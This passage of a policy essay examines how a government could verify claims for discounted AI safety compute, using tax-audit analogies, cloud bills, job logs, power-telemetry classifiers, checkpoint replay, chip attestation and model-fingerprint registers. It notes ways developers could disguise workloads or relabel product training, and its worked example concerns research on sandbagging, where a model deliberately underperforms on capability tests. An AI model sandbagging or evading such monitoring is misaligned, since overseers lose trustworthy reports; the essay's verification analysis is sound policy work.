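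This seems to work well, given the 1.3% error rate, and in February 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, judged the approach good value for money. But that rate comes from desk reviews by HMRC's own large-business caseworkers. A desk review is a weaker test than a full audit if a company has misdescribed its work consistently in all the documents it submits.

If auditors fully examined every frontier developer each year, p would depend only on how often they recognised a false claim. The developer in the example expects to lose $680 million by cheating if they recognise 90% of false claims, but still expects to gain $100 million if they recognise only 25%. No audit catches everything, and HMRC adds an allowance to its estimates for errors that its caseworkers missed.

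There are too few frontier developers for random sampling to estimate an error rate for the industry, but auditors could sample the work inside each company. In the example, the developer claims $1.5 billion of safety compute, of which $1 billion is ordinary training. Suppose the auditors draw five pieces of work at random, with each piece's chance of selection proportional to its cost. The chance that all five are genuine safety research is 1 in 243. If the developer had relabeled only 24% of its claim, the average in the Chinese study, the auditors would miss the problem about a quarter of the time with five draws and about 6% of the time with ten.

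The government could also apply the error rate from the sample to the whole claim. If a fifth of the sampled compute didn't qualify, the developer would lose a fifth of its discount. It would then gain nothing by spreading false entries over thousands of jobs.

### Checking before payment or afterwards

HMRC makes some checks before paying a claim and others afterwards. Checking first protects public money, but an average check took 246 days in 2023–24, a long wait for a small company. If HMRC pays first, an honest company gets its money quickly but may learn much later that it must repay some of it. HMRC generally has 12 months from the date of the claim to open a check.

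A government could charge large developers the full price for compute and refund the discount after the annual audit, so that it would never have to recover money from a company that had already spent it. A frontier developer could afford the wait, since financing a $200 million discount for 246 days at 8% interest would cost about $11 million. Start-ups might need the discount immediately, but the sums at risk would be smaller.

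Britain also lets some companies ask for approval before they claim, but few have used this "advance assurance". *R&D tax relief advance clearances*, by the accountancy firm BDO, puts the number of applications in 2023–24 at around 80, or about one for every 760 claims. One reason is that only small companies claiming for the first time could apply, as HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* notes.

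Another reason, which applies to any voluntary scheme, is that companies give up their chance of escaping a check when they ask for approval. That chance is worth most to a company with a doubtful claim, so voluntary approval mainly helps cautious, honest claimants. In ICAEW's *R&D Tax Relief Advance Clearance Consultation* (2025), accountants predicted that many companies would rather wait and answer questions only if HMRC selected their claim.

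HMRC opened a broader pilot on May 18, 2026, which will run for 12 months alongside the old service. It is free, voluntary and open to most small and medium-sized companies. According to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026), a company can ask about up to two of four points:

- whether its project counts as research
- whether its overseas spending qualifies
- which company may claim for contracted-out work
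- whether it is exempt from a cap linked to its payroll taxes

HMRC aims to reply within 40 days, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026). That is much faster than an average check, probably in part because the questions are narrow.

None of the four questions is about how much the company spent. An official who approves a project in March can't know whether the company will report its costs honestly in December, or whether the project will have changed by then. This would matter even more with compute, because a developer could win approval for a safety experiment and then use the reserved chips for something else. The approval would have to cover only the work the developer described, and the developer would have to repay the discount on any other work.

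Approval in advance can settle what the rules mean before anyone has spent money relying on them, and a later audit can establish what the developer did. A safety tier for frontier developers would need both, and approval would have to be compulsory so that developers with doubtful claims couldn't avoid it.

### False facts and aggressive readings of the law

Audits work best against false statements of fact. If a developer claims that its safety team used 50 million GPU-hours when the team used 15 million, invoices, project records and staff interviews can expose the difference. A false figure is hard to hide because many people inside the company will know the truth and the false records have to agree with one another.

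An aggressive reading of the law can survive an audit that finds every fact accurate. Auditors could confirm everything Meta told the IRS about its data centers without settling whether the chips count as supplies.

Penalties are weaker against such readings too. At HMRC's forum, officials said they tell an honest disagreement about the law from carelessness by looking at what the company knew, what it asked and how it put its figures together. A large developer can prepare by getting a written opinion from a respected law firm and keeping careful records. If it then loses, it will probably have to repay the money with interest but pay no fine, so even a $400 million claim with a 90% chance of losing is worth $40 million on average before legal costs.

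Fining every developer whose claim fails would also deter honest ones. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that its $400 million claim has a 60% chance of success. If the fine for a rejected claim were twice the amount claimed, the developer would lose $80 million on average by applying. This would be a serious fault in a scheme meant to encourage safety research, whose definition is likely to be unclear for years.

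Expert auditors would help up to a point. HMRC says its caseworkers test evidence against the rules and don't present themselves as experts in the claimant's field. At the forum, it refused to send complex cases to sector specialists because it considered this a disproportionate use of resources. Specialists would clearly be worth hiring for a handful of claims of hundreds of millions of dollars each. They could recognise an ordinary training run that had been labelled a safety experiment. But two specialists could agree about what a run did and still disagree about whether it should legally count as safety research.

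Only 2% of the claims in the first British audit were genuine attempts that misread the technical rules. The proportion would probably be much higher among frontier developers, because they have the lawyers to avoid simple mistakes and enough money at stake to test the definitions. The British reforms may also be running out of easy cases. *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), by the advisory firm ABGI UK, notes that HMRC projects no fall below 5.3%, and suggests that the remaining errors increasingly depend on judgement.

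The most useful defence against an aggressive reading of the rules is to make the developer disclose it before receiving any money. HMRC already encourages large companies to do this, and a compute tier could require it. A developer that wanted to count a whole base model as safety research would have to say so on the application and explain why. If officials refused the discount, the developer could still argue for its reading in court, but it would not have the money during the years the case took. Hiding the reading would mean making a false statement on the form, which is much easier to audit and penalise than an aggressive reading.

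## What machine records can prove about a workload

An auditor who doubts a developer's account of its computing can check it against the machines' bills, logs, meter readings and saved models. American fuel tax authorities once had a similar problem and solved much of it by dyeing untaxed fuel.

### Red dye in diesel fuel

The United States taxes diesel that vehicles burn on public roads but exempts other uses. AAMVA's *Dyed Diesel Fuel Fraud Detection and Enforcement Best Practices*, a guide from an association of motor vehicle agencies, lists farm, construction and other off-road equipment among the exempt uses. Heating oil, which is also untaxed, works just as well in a truck. A trucker could therefore buy untaxed fuel and burn it on the road, and it looked the same as taxed fuel.

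In October 1993 the federal government began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel at the point of distribution. An inspector who found red fuel in a truck on the highway could then establish a violation without tracing any invoices.

Marion and Muehlegger found in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (2008) that sales of taxed diesel then rose by 26%, while sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. If people had previously been buying all of that extra diesel untaxed, about a fifth of road diesel had been escaping the tax. The effect was larger in states with higher tax rates and in states where audits probably cost more.

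Heating oil sales responded more to temperature after the dye was introduced than before. This is further evidence of evasion, because households burn more heating oil in a cold winter and trucks do not. Evasion had also reduced the revenue from tax increases, with a 10% rise in the tax rate before the dye bringing in about 6% more revenue, compared with an estimated 8.5% if nobody had evaded.

Some evaders adapted by switching fuels. In the working-paper version, Marion and Muehlegger found that after the change, sales rose for kerosene and jet fuel, which contained no dye and could replace untaxed diesel.

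The dye worked because the supplier added it before the buyer got the fuel, it stayed in the fuel, and inspectors could look for it where only taxed fuel belonged. An hour of computing can't hold a mark because nothing of it remains afterward. But a training run leaves a model, a file that anyone with access can fingerprint. The closest equivalent of a truck's tank is a server that answers paying customers. If officials had fingerprints of every model that developers trained at a discount, and could compare them with the models on product servers, they would have something close to red dye. To trust the fingerprints, though, they would first need to know how much computing took place, what kind it was, and which model came out of it.

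### Cloud bills and customer records

The least intrusive evidence comes from cloud companies, which rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that these companies keep records for AI regulators, much as banks do for financial regulators. Cloud companies already know who each customer is, what hardware it rented and for how long, because they need this information for billing. Customers can falsify some identity details but can hardly alter the billing data.

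A bill sets an upper limit on what the customer can have computed:

operations ≤ chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second for each chip

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together, the chips could do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Large jobs rarely use a chip's full speed, and at 40% utilisation the total would be about 10²⁵. The rental bill would show 7.2 million chip-hours. If the developer claimed a discount on 10 million chip-hours, an auditor could reject the excess without knowing anything about AI.

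Bills reveal little that a competitor could use, except perhaps when a large run was under way. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rated billing records "currently deployable". Their main weakness is incomplete coverage, because each cloud company has records of only its own customers, and there are no rental bills for machines that a developer owns. Records from a cloud business in the same group as the laboratory are also weak evidence, because that business may gain from the laboratory's discount.

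Cloud companies could also ask customers what the computing is for. Ansari describes "know-your-customer" rules, modelled on banking, that would require cloud companies to verify who ultimately owns a customer and record its stated purpose. Heim and colleagues suggest checking such declarations against automatic estimates of what kind of job ran. Declarations are useful because they put the customer's account on record. But cloud companies normally design their systems so that they can't inspect a customer's code or data. They can check that a "training run" looks like training, but they can't verify a claim that it is "for safety research".

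The United States has tried a limited version. An October 2023 executive order directed cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry this out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Job logs

A bill shows what a developer rented but not how much of it the safety team and the product team each used. To find that out, an auditor needs the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. A typical log records who submitted each job, when it started and ended, and how many chips it used.

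Auditors can check a developer's logs against its bills. If the bills add up to 100 million chip-hours and the logs account for only 80 million, the developer has to explain the other 20 million. The pattern of jobs can also suggest what the chips were used for. Hundreds of short runs on a few dozen chips look like experiments, while a single job that occupies 20,000 chips for two months is probably training a large base model.

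The project name in a log is much weaker evidence, because an employee typed it. An auditor might apply a version of the heating oil test by checking whether computing labeled "safety" rises and falls with the size of the safety team or with product launch dates. The result would still be ambiguous, because safety testing also peaks before a launch.

Researchers have used logs to infer what kind of computation was running, a task they call workload classification. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster as a public test, with scheduler logs and measurements of processor use, memory use and temperature. The jobs trained ten kinds of neural network for images, language and graphs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy. They cautioned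 that researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Logs reveal more than bills do. A rival who read a year of them would learn how many chips each team had and which experiments the company had scaled up or dropped. An auditor would therefore need a legal duty of confidentiality, as tax inspectors have. Logging uses ordinary technology, since any large cluster already needs a scheduler. But logs are harder to rely on when a developer runs its own machines, because the developer also writes the logs.

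### Power and network measurements

Physical measurements rely less on the developer's word. Training repeats a cycle many times. In each cycle, the chip processes a batch of examples, calculates how each of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) contributed to the errors, and then updates the weights. Using a model to answer questions involves only the first of these steps. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power in every training cycle.

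Several experiments in 2026 tested how well such signals identify training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) describe a classifier that separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to any code, data or weights. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the data center B200: 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

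The developer's own software reports those readings, so an auditor must either trust that software or have the chip protect the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and used a classifier to sort the traces into training, inference and non-AI computing. The classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data.

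In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on recordings of the declared work, in this case an idle chip and a chip serving a model, and had it flag anything different. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The approach suits a system of declarations because the auditor doesn't have to anticipate every kind of undeclared work, but it requires an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of that recording, the detector flagged idle periods almost continuously.

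A meter on a whole building would be less intrusive than a probe on each chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the cycle of a large training run, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. They found that a meter taking two readings a second would be fast enough to detect this cycle. Their power data came from a simulation, so the result still needs a test in a real data center.

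| Experiment | Signal | What the classifier had to tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings, nine chip models | Training and everything else | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | Declared work and anything else | At least 99.9% of five-second windows with undeclared training flagged; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
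| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a simulated data center | A large training run and declared inference | At least 96% of training detected, with a 1% false-alarm rate |

A motivated user can disguise a workload, and detection can then become much less reliable.

These accuracy figures can mislead even when users are honest. In the baseline test by Rahman and Tajdari, the classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose an auditor applies it to 10,000 jobs that a developer has declared as inference, of which 100 are really training. It would flag 99 of the training jobs and about 303 honest ones, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. False alarms also increase with the number of chips. If Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours were typical of each chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. Classifiers like these are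 accurate enough to help an auditor choose which jobs to examine, but not to refuse a discount automatically.

A more basic problem for a safety tier is that classes such as training and inference don't correspond to purposes. Safety researchers train models and also run inference for hours to test whether a model deceives people, and product teams do both too. A perfect classifier would help a government charge different rates for training and inference, but it would not separate a safety team's training from a product team's.

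Network traffic is slightly better evidence of what a workload is for. During a large training run, chips exchange a lot of data with one another and little with the outside world. A model that serves customers receives questions and sends answers all day. If a developer says a cluster is for research only, steady traffic with a million outside addresses would be hard to explain. Cloud companies already meter the data that enters and leaves, so this check needs nothing new.

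Devices that intercept traffic between chips could establish much more, including whether the cluster ran only the declared job. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think some versions could be added to existing chips, but say the idea still poses technical, logistical and security problems. Such a device could also access the developer's models and data, which a power meter does not reveal.

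### Checkpoints and training records

An auditor has to look inside a run to find out which model it produced and from what data. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. Together with the data, code and settings, these checkpoints record how the model was trained.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that governments monitor compute to enforce rules on large training runs. In one mechanism credited to Shavit, chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, which an inspector can compare with the declared runs. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied how a developer could convince a sceptic that particular data had produced a particular model. One of their tests uses the fact that a model briefly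 does unusually well on examples it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data that the developer says came immediately before it, the record is probably false.

Newer systems repeat parts of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a run into segments. For each segment, the developer saves the model at the start and end, notes which data it used, and publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. A random draw then decides which segments the checker will examine. The checker loads the starting model, repeats the training steps, and measures how far the result is from the recorded end point. Because the developer publishes the hash before the draw, it can't correct only the segments it knows the checker will examine.

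Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested a similar method on fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. If a run has N steps, k of them are false and the auditor repeats s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is:

1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of N. An auditor who checks ten of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding a false step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten.

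A false discount claim would usually involve more than a few steps. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on examples of dangerous requests, but a tenth of the 200 steps actually used sales conversations. Ten checks would expose this about 66% of the time, and 30 checks about 97%. If the run had a million steps and the same false share, 30 checks would still expose it about 96% of the time. The number of checks therefore needn't grow with the size of the run, which matters when a run costs $500 million.

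Repeating a training step is conclusive only if honest training gives the same result twice, which it may not, because tiny rounding differences can accumulate. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, but frontier models are much larger and train on thousands of chips at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes repeating parts of a run in a data center that both sides trust, which could verify practically everything about the run. It estimates that Shavit's snapshots are one to five years away.

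These checks also require a developer to disclose the most. The auditor in *ReplayAudit* needs the model, the checkpoints and the training data, which are most of what a competitor would want to steal. Cryptography may eventually reduce how much must be disclosed. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how the model scored without revealing its weights. The proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, so it suits a discount based on results. Such a discount would again rely on safety benchmarks, which are a weak measure because scores on many of them improve whenever a model becomes more capable.

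Among these records, training data is the best clue to a workload's purpose. A run that trains on thousands of attempts to extract weapons advice looks like safety work, and one that trains on tax returns looks like work on a product for accountants. But much data, including most human feedback, fits both safety work and product development.

### Signed statements from the chips

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what software it is running. It is meant to let an outsider trust a computer without trusting its owner.

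*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes roughly how an outsider can verify the state of an Nvidia chip. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip. When an outsider asks for proof, the chip signs a report on its state, and a series of certificates links the signature to Nvidia. The outsider checks the certificates, then the signature, and compares the report with reference values for approved software.

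*EnclaveX* (2026) describes the chip's report as verifying that the device is a genuine Nvidia chip of a certain generation, running in a protected mode. The main processor can add a signed measurement of the software it loaded at launch. Together, the report and the measurement can show that a known program started on a real chip and that nobody had changed the program. But the measurement is only another fingerprint, so it doesn't show what the program can be used for unless somebody has already read the program.

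Attestation protects trade secrets better than repeated training does. The protected mode encrypts the model and its data so that even the data center's owner can't read them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers systems in which this protection extends across several linked chips. But the encryption also keeps out an auditor unless the developer agrees in advance on what the machine will report.

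*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which would add a separate security processor to each AI chip. These processors would issue signed receipts for each job and combine them into broader statements, such as the total computing behind a model. The developer could show the statement and keep the receipts private only if a machine can derive the statement from them automatically. Otherwise, a person would have to inspect the details in a controlled room. Adding up operations is easy to automate, but deciding whether a run counted as safety research takes judgement, so claims for a safety tier would often need this inspection.

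Ordinary attestation is already on the market, but hardware that meters AI computing for a regulator is not. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A government that introduced a compute tier in 2027 would therefore have to rely on bills, logs and meters at first.

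Most of this research is about treaties between rival states, which is a harder problem in some ways. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that nobody has undeclared computing. They judge that the technical methods can probably be circumvented until there is substantial progress, and that whistleblower programmes are closer to ready. A developer that wants a discount has no reason to hide the computing it wants discounted, because the discount applies only to what it declares. A government can also refuse the discount to anyone who doesn't provide the records, which is much simpler than forcing a foreign state to open its data centers. Undeclared computing would matter again if the tier charged extra for some uses.

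### Two identical runs

Suppose all these tools work perfectly, and two teams at a developer start with the same model. Both train it on the same 400,000 conversations in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests, using the same code, settings and random numbers. Each run uses 2,000 chips for 20 days, or 960,000 chip-hours, and costs $1.92 million at $2 per chip-hour. A 40% discount would save $768,000 per run.

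The first team wants to know whether a model that has learned to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge. It will spend the following months testing the model in a laboratory and publish what it finds. The second team wants a chatbot that banks will be comfortable buying.

The bills are the same, and the logs differ only in the names of the teams and projects. The power readings show two training runs. Training can be repeated exactly, so the two finished models could match in every digit and have the same fingerprint. An auditor could repeat every step of both runs and find both records accurate. The chips could sign accurate statements that the same approved program ran twice.

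The only differences are in what the teams planned and what they did afterwards. Machine records can establish how much computing took place, what kind it was and which model resulted, but they can't establish during the run what anyone will do with the model. Better sensors won't change this, because there is no physical difference to detect when training ends. If the law defines purpose by intention, the evidence has to come from project plans, emails and interviews. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI rules in general, even perfect verification of a technical rule leaves open whether the rule achieves the policy's goal.

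### Following the model after training

The auditor could wait, because the second team's model will eventually run on servers that answer queries from banks. If both the training and this later use leave records, officials can connect the two.

Suppose developers must enter the fingerprint of every model they train at a discount in a confidential register. Every later run records which model it started from, and product servers record which models they load. The second team registers its run as safety research in March, with fingerprint A. In May it adjusts the model's tone in a short run at the ordinary price, producing a model with fingerprint B. In July the company's product servers load B. The records link B to the discounted run in March, and the developer gets a bill for $768,000. The first team's copy never appears on a product server, so that team keeps its discount.

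The entry for May is essential because even a tiny change to a model gives it a new hash. Fuel dye was better in this respect, since it stayed visible when someone mixed red fuel with clear fuel. Attestation could make the entries from product servers more reliable. Until hardware that supports it is common, the register would depend on the developer's logs, backed by rerunning randomly chosen training steps and by penalties for leaving out a run.

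The register would disclose fairly little, since a fingerprint reveals nothing about a model's contents. It would show which of a company's models were derived from others, which is sensitive information but much less so than the models themselves.

A link between a discounted run and a product doesn't prove that anyone lied in March, because the second team might not have found its customer until June. The government can reclaim the discount in either case, but to penalize false labelling, it would need evidence of what the team intended when it filed the claim.

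Some benefits would also reach products without appearing in the records. If the new product is a separate model trained on A's answers, the fingerprints won't link the two models, and officials would need a record of where the training data came from. If the second team learns from its discounted run that a cheaper data mixture works just as well, it can use that lesson in the next product without copying any file.

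An empty register also doesn't prove that the work was research. If the second team's chatbot had tested badly with customers and the company had cancelled it in June, no product server would have loaded the model, and the developer would have kept $768,000 for work on a failed product.

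## The verification each kind of tier would need

Fingerprints and repayment rules suit a discount that depends on the research topic. A government could instead base the discount on the user, the type of computation or a published result. Each design needs different records and a different checker.

| | User status | Type of computation | Research subject | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
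| What the claimant must prove | Its size, owners and sponsors | That the chips did, say, inference and not training | That the run studied an eligible question | That everyone can use the result, and that the claimed compute produced it |
| Records | Payroll, share registers, funding contracts | Bills, job logs, power readings | Project plans, job logs, training data, interviews | The publication, its code and the logs behind it |
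| Likely checker | Tax office or grant agency | Cloud company or technical inspector | Subject experts with a duty of secrecy | Any reader for the result, an expert for the compute |
| Gaming that remains | Product work by eligible users and their partners | Rearranging a job so that more of it falls in the cheap class | Describing dual-purpose work by its safety side | Publishing minor results and charging too much compute to them |
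| Cost to honest users | A form each year | Metering on every machine | Staff time for registration and reviews | A long wait for the money |
| What they disclose | Ownership and contracts | Size and timing of runs | Unpublished plans and data | The result, to rivals as well |

A small company can prove its status in an afternoon, and the government never has to look at its research. But a size limit can distort the company's other decisions. If companies with fewer than 500 employees got a 40% discount, one with 499 employees and an annual compute bill of $10 million would lose $4 million a year by hiring one more person, so it would probably use contractors instead. The discount also wouldn't reach safety research at frontier developers, because none of them is small.

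Machine evidence is best at identifying the type of computation, but developers can change the type without changing its purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and a training step then favours the attempts that worked. Suppose inference costs 40% less than training and the attempts use 80% of the compute in a $100 million run. The developer could make the attempts on separate servers, book them as inference and save $32 million, and every meter reading would be correct. The government could treat inference as training whenever its output later trains a model, but officials would have to trace the output, which they can't do with a power meter.

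When a developer publishes a result, the amount of compute behind it is hard to verify. A developer might publish a $2 million experiment and claim $12 million, explaining that five earlier attempts failed. That could well be true, but a developer could also report product runs as failed attempts. Some safety findings, such as a reliable way past a model's safeguards, are too dangerous to publish. A government institute could receive those in confidence, though its staff would then have to do the checking that readers do for a public paper.

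For public science, publication is probably the best condition, because the government wants open results in return. For start-ups, status is a good enough condition. Neither condition gets a large commercial developer to do more safety research, so a government with that aim needs the research-subject tier, which is the hardest of the four to check.

### Whether anyone can verify purpose

A short argument concludes that such a tier can't work:

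1. Purpose is a matter of intention.
2. Intention leaves no machine record.
3. A tier is enforceable only if its condition leaves a record.
4. So a purpose-based tier is unenforceable.

The argument has a gap because line 2 refers to a "machine record" but line 3 refers only to a "record". A memo is a record, although no chip produced it. To close the gap, a defender has to claim either that intention leaves no record of any kind, which is untrue of most companies, or that officials can enforce a rule only with machine records, which is untrue of most law. Each premise is also doubtful on its own.

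The best objection to equating purpose with intention is that a legislature can define purpose by observable facts. An inspector enforcing the fuel tax needs to know only that red diesel was in the tank of a truck on the highway, not what the trucker meant to do with it. A compute law could similarly count a training run as safety research if the developer registered it beforehand, trained on the kind of data it had described, and didn't sell the resulting model within five years.

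Stand-ins for purpose misclassify some projects, and a defender of the argument can fairly say that they no longer measure purpose. How much this matters depends on the number of errors and who bears them. Suppose that 80 of 100 discounted projects are real safety research and 20 are attempts to build products. Fifteen of the 20 reach customers, so their developers repay the discount, while the other five fail and their developers keep it. Eight of the 80 research projects later find a commercial use, and their developers repay too. The rule classifies 87 projects correctly. The eight honest developers lose a discount on models that now earn money, which seems tolerable, but the public also pays for the discounts on five failed products.

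Intention leaves no machine record in a single run examined alone, as the two identical runs showed. That claim is much less convincing for a two-year project, in which staff choose data, schedule tests, reserve servers for customers and eventually decide whether to deploy the model. Later deployment alone can't establish what the team originally intended, but a team that had booked product servers before training began would find it hard to claim a change of mind.

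AI agents may weaken this premise further. A human researcher can pursue an aim without writing it down, but someone has to tell an agent what to do, and those instructions stay in the logs. A developer could write misleading instructions to deceive an auditor, but the agent would then tend to do the wrong work.

Courts regularly enforce conditions for which no direct record exists. For example, they infer from conduct whether a killing was deliberate, or whether a director knew that a tax return was false. A government also does not need to catch everyone, since a large enough fine deters false claims even when auditors miss many of them. It can also put the burden of proof on the claimant, so that a developer without convincing records pays the ordinary price.

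This last answer would deny the discount to an honest team that keeps poor notes and may let a dishonest team with good lawyers keep it. Trials about intention are also too slow for the thousands of jobs a large developer runs each day. So the argument does work against a tier in which officials must know a developer's intention when it buys the compute and never check again. It doesn't rule out a tier in which officials pay the discount later, sample the work and can take the money back.

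### A minimum package for a research-subject tier

Such a tier would need at least six rules, and removing any of them would leave an easy way to cheat.

Before a run, the developer registers the project by filing the research question, the planned chip-hours, the type of data and the people who will get the results. Without registration, a developer could wait until the end of the year and pick whichever runs sounded most like safety research to label that way. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason, so that they can't quietly change the question after seeing the answer. Research plans change, so the developer should be able to file dated amendments.

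Under metered use, the discount covers only the chip-hours that job logs assign to a registered project, and officials check the logs against bills or power readings. Otherwise, a developer could register a real project that needs five million chip-hours and claim the discount on fifteen million.

All companies under common control share one account, which records every affiliate's registrations, hours and discounts. This stops two subsidiaries from claiming for the same work and a new subsidiary from starting with a clean history.

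*Market-price tests on internal bills* stop a group from raising the subsidy by overcharging itself. They are the easiest part to replace, since a fixed payment per chip-hour would prevent the same thing with fewer disputes.

Registration and metering show what a developer said and how much compute it used, but a dishonest developer can register product training under a safety title. Experts would therefore have to review a random sample of projects by reading the plans, looking at the data and talking to the staff. Because the sample is random, the developer can't prepare a few showpiece projects for them.

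A developer that later sells the model must repay the discount. This catches projects that looked like research even to experts but became products. The rule has to cover adjusted and distilled copies, and the developer should pay interest. Without interest, a developer that repaid a $200 million discount after two years would still have gained about $33 million, assuming it could earn 8% a year on the money.

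The package doesn't depend on new chips. It also doesn't stop displacement, so a government that wanted to pay only for additional research would have to add a baseline.

### One project from registration to repayment

Suppose a developer wants to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. It plans to train 20 models to sandbag and then build a detector to spot them. In January it registers the project at 10 million chip-hours. The market price is $2 per chip-hour, so a 40% discount would be worth $8 million.

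The early models fail to learn the habit, and in April the team files an amendment for another million hours. By September the logs show 11.5 million hours under the project's code. The developer rents its chips from a cloud business in the same group, at $3 an hour, so the bill comes to $34.5 million. The developer claims 40% of that, or $13.8 million.

Officials remove the 500,000 hours that nobody registered. They also find that an outside laboratory pays $2 an hour for a similar cluster, so they use that price. The discount falls to $8.8 million. A sister company applies for a discount on 600,000 hours of tests on the same models, but officials refuse it because those hours are already in the group's account.

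The reviewers then draw ten pieces of work at random, with larger pieces more likely to be drawn. Nine match the registration, but one is a run that made a customer-service model sound friendlier. One bad result in ten is weak evidence about the whole project, because the true share could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. So the reviewers draw 40 more and find three further product runs. That makes four in 50, or 8%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 19%. Officials cut the discount by 8%, to $8.1 million. Whether they also impose a fine depends on whether the interviews show that four employees picked the wrong code from a menu by mistake or that a manager told them to use the safety code.

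Suppose the review takes five experts a month, at $40,000 each. The $200,000 total is about 2.5% of the discount, which is reasonable. For a start-up with a $100,000 discount, the same review would cost twice the discount, so the full package makes sense only for large claims.

Two years later, the developer builds the detector into a chatbot it sells. The detector used a tenth of the eligible hours, so its share of the discount was about $810,000, and with interest the developer owes about $944,000. This is awkward because the government presumably wanted safety tools to end up in real products. Waiving repayment for every safety tool would lead developers to describe ordinary product components as safety tools, so a better exception would apply only if the developer gave the detector to everyone for free. The developer could still sell its chatbot, and its rivals could use the detector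 the public helped pay for.

### Who could do the checking

Some frontier developers will soon have outside auditors anyway. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

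Under the accord, auditors assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that those controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. An internal team also checks the controls, and a board committee receives the reports.

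This list does not include how a company divides its compute, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control worked even if the company had booked half its product training as safety research. But to establish that a company monitors all its models during training, an auditor needs a complete list of training runs, which is also where an audit of compute claims would start.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. It would matter even more if a discount depended on the assessment. As Meta's auditor, EY approved the company's tax treatment of its data centers and then pitched the idea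 to others. A government should therefore choose the auditor for compute claims itself and bar any firm that helped to prepare them.

Anthropic's plans come closer to what a compute tier would need. In September its chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic says the evaluators will monitor metrics such as those it has published, which include how it allocates compute. By November the work had begun, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

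These evaluators would at least see a company sort its compute by purpose. But Anthropic gets no discount for reporting a higher safety share. If a developer had a $10 billion compute bill and a 40% discount on safety compute, each extra percentage point classified as safety would save it $40 million, and its staff would start to argue about what counts as safety.

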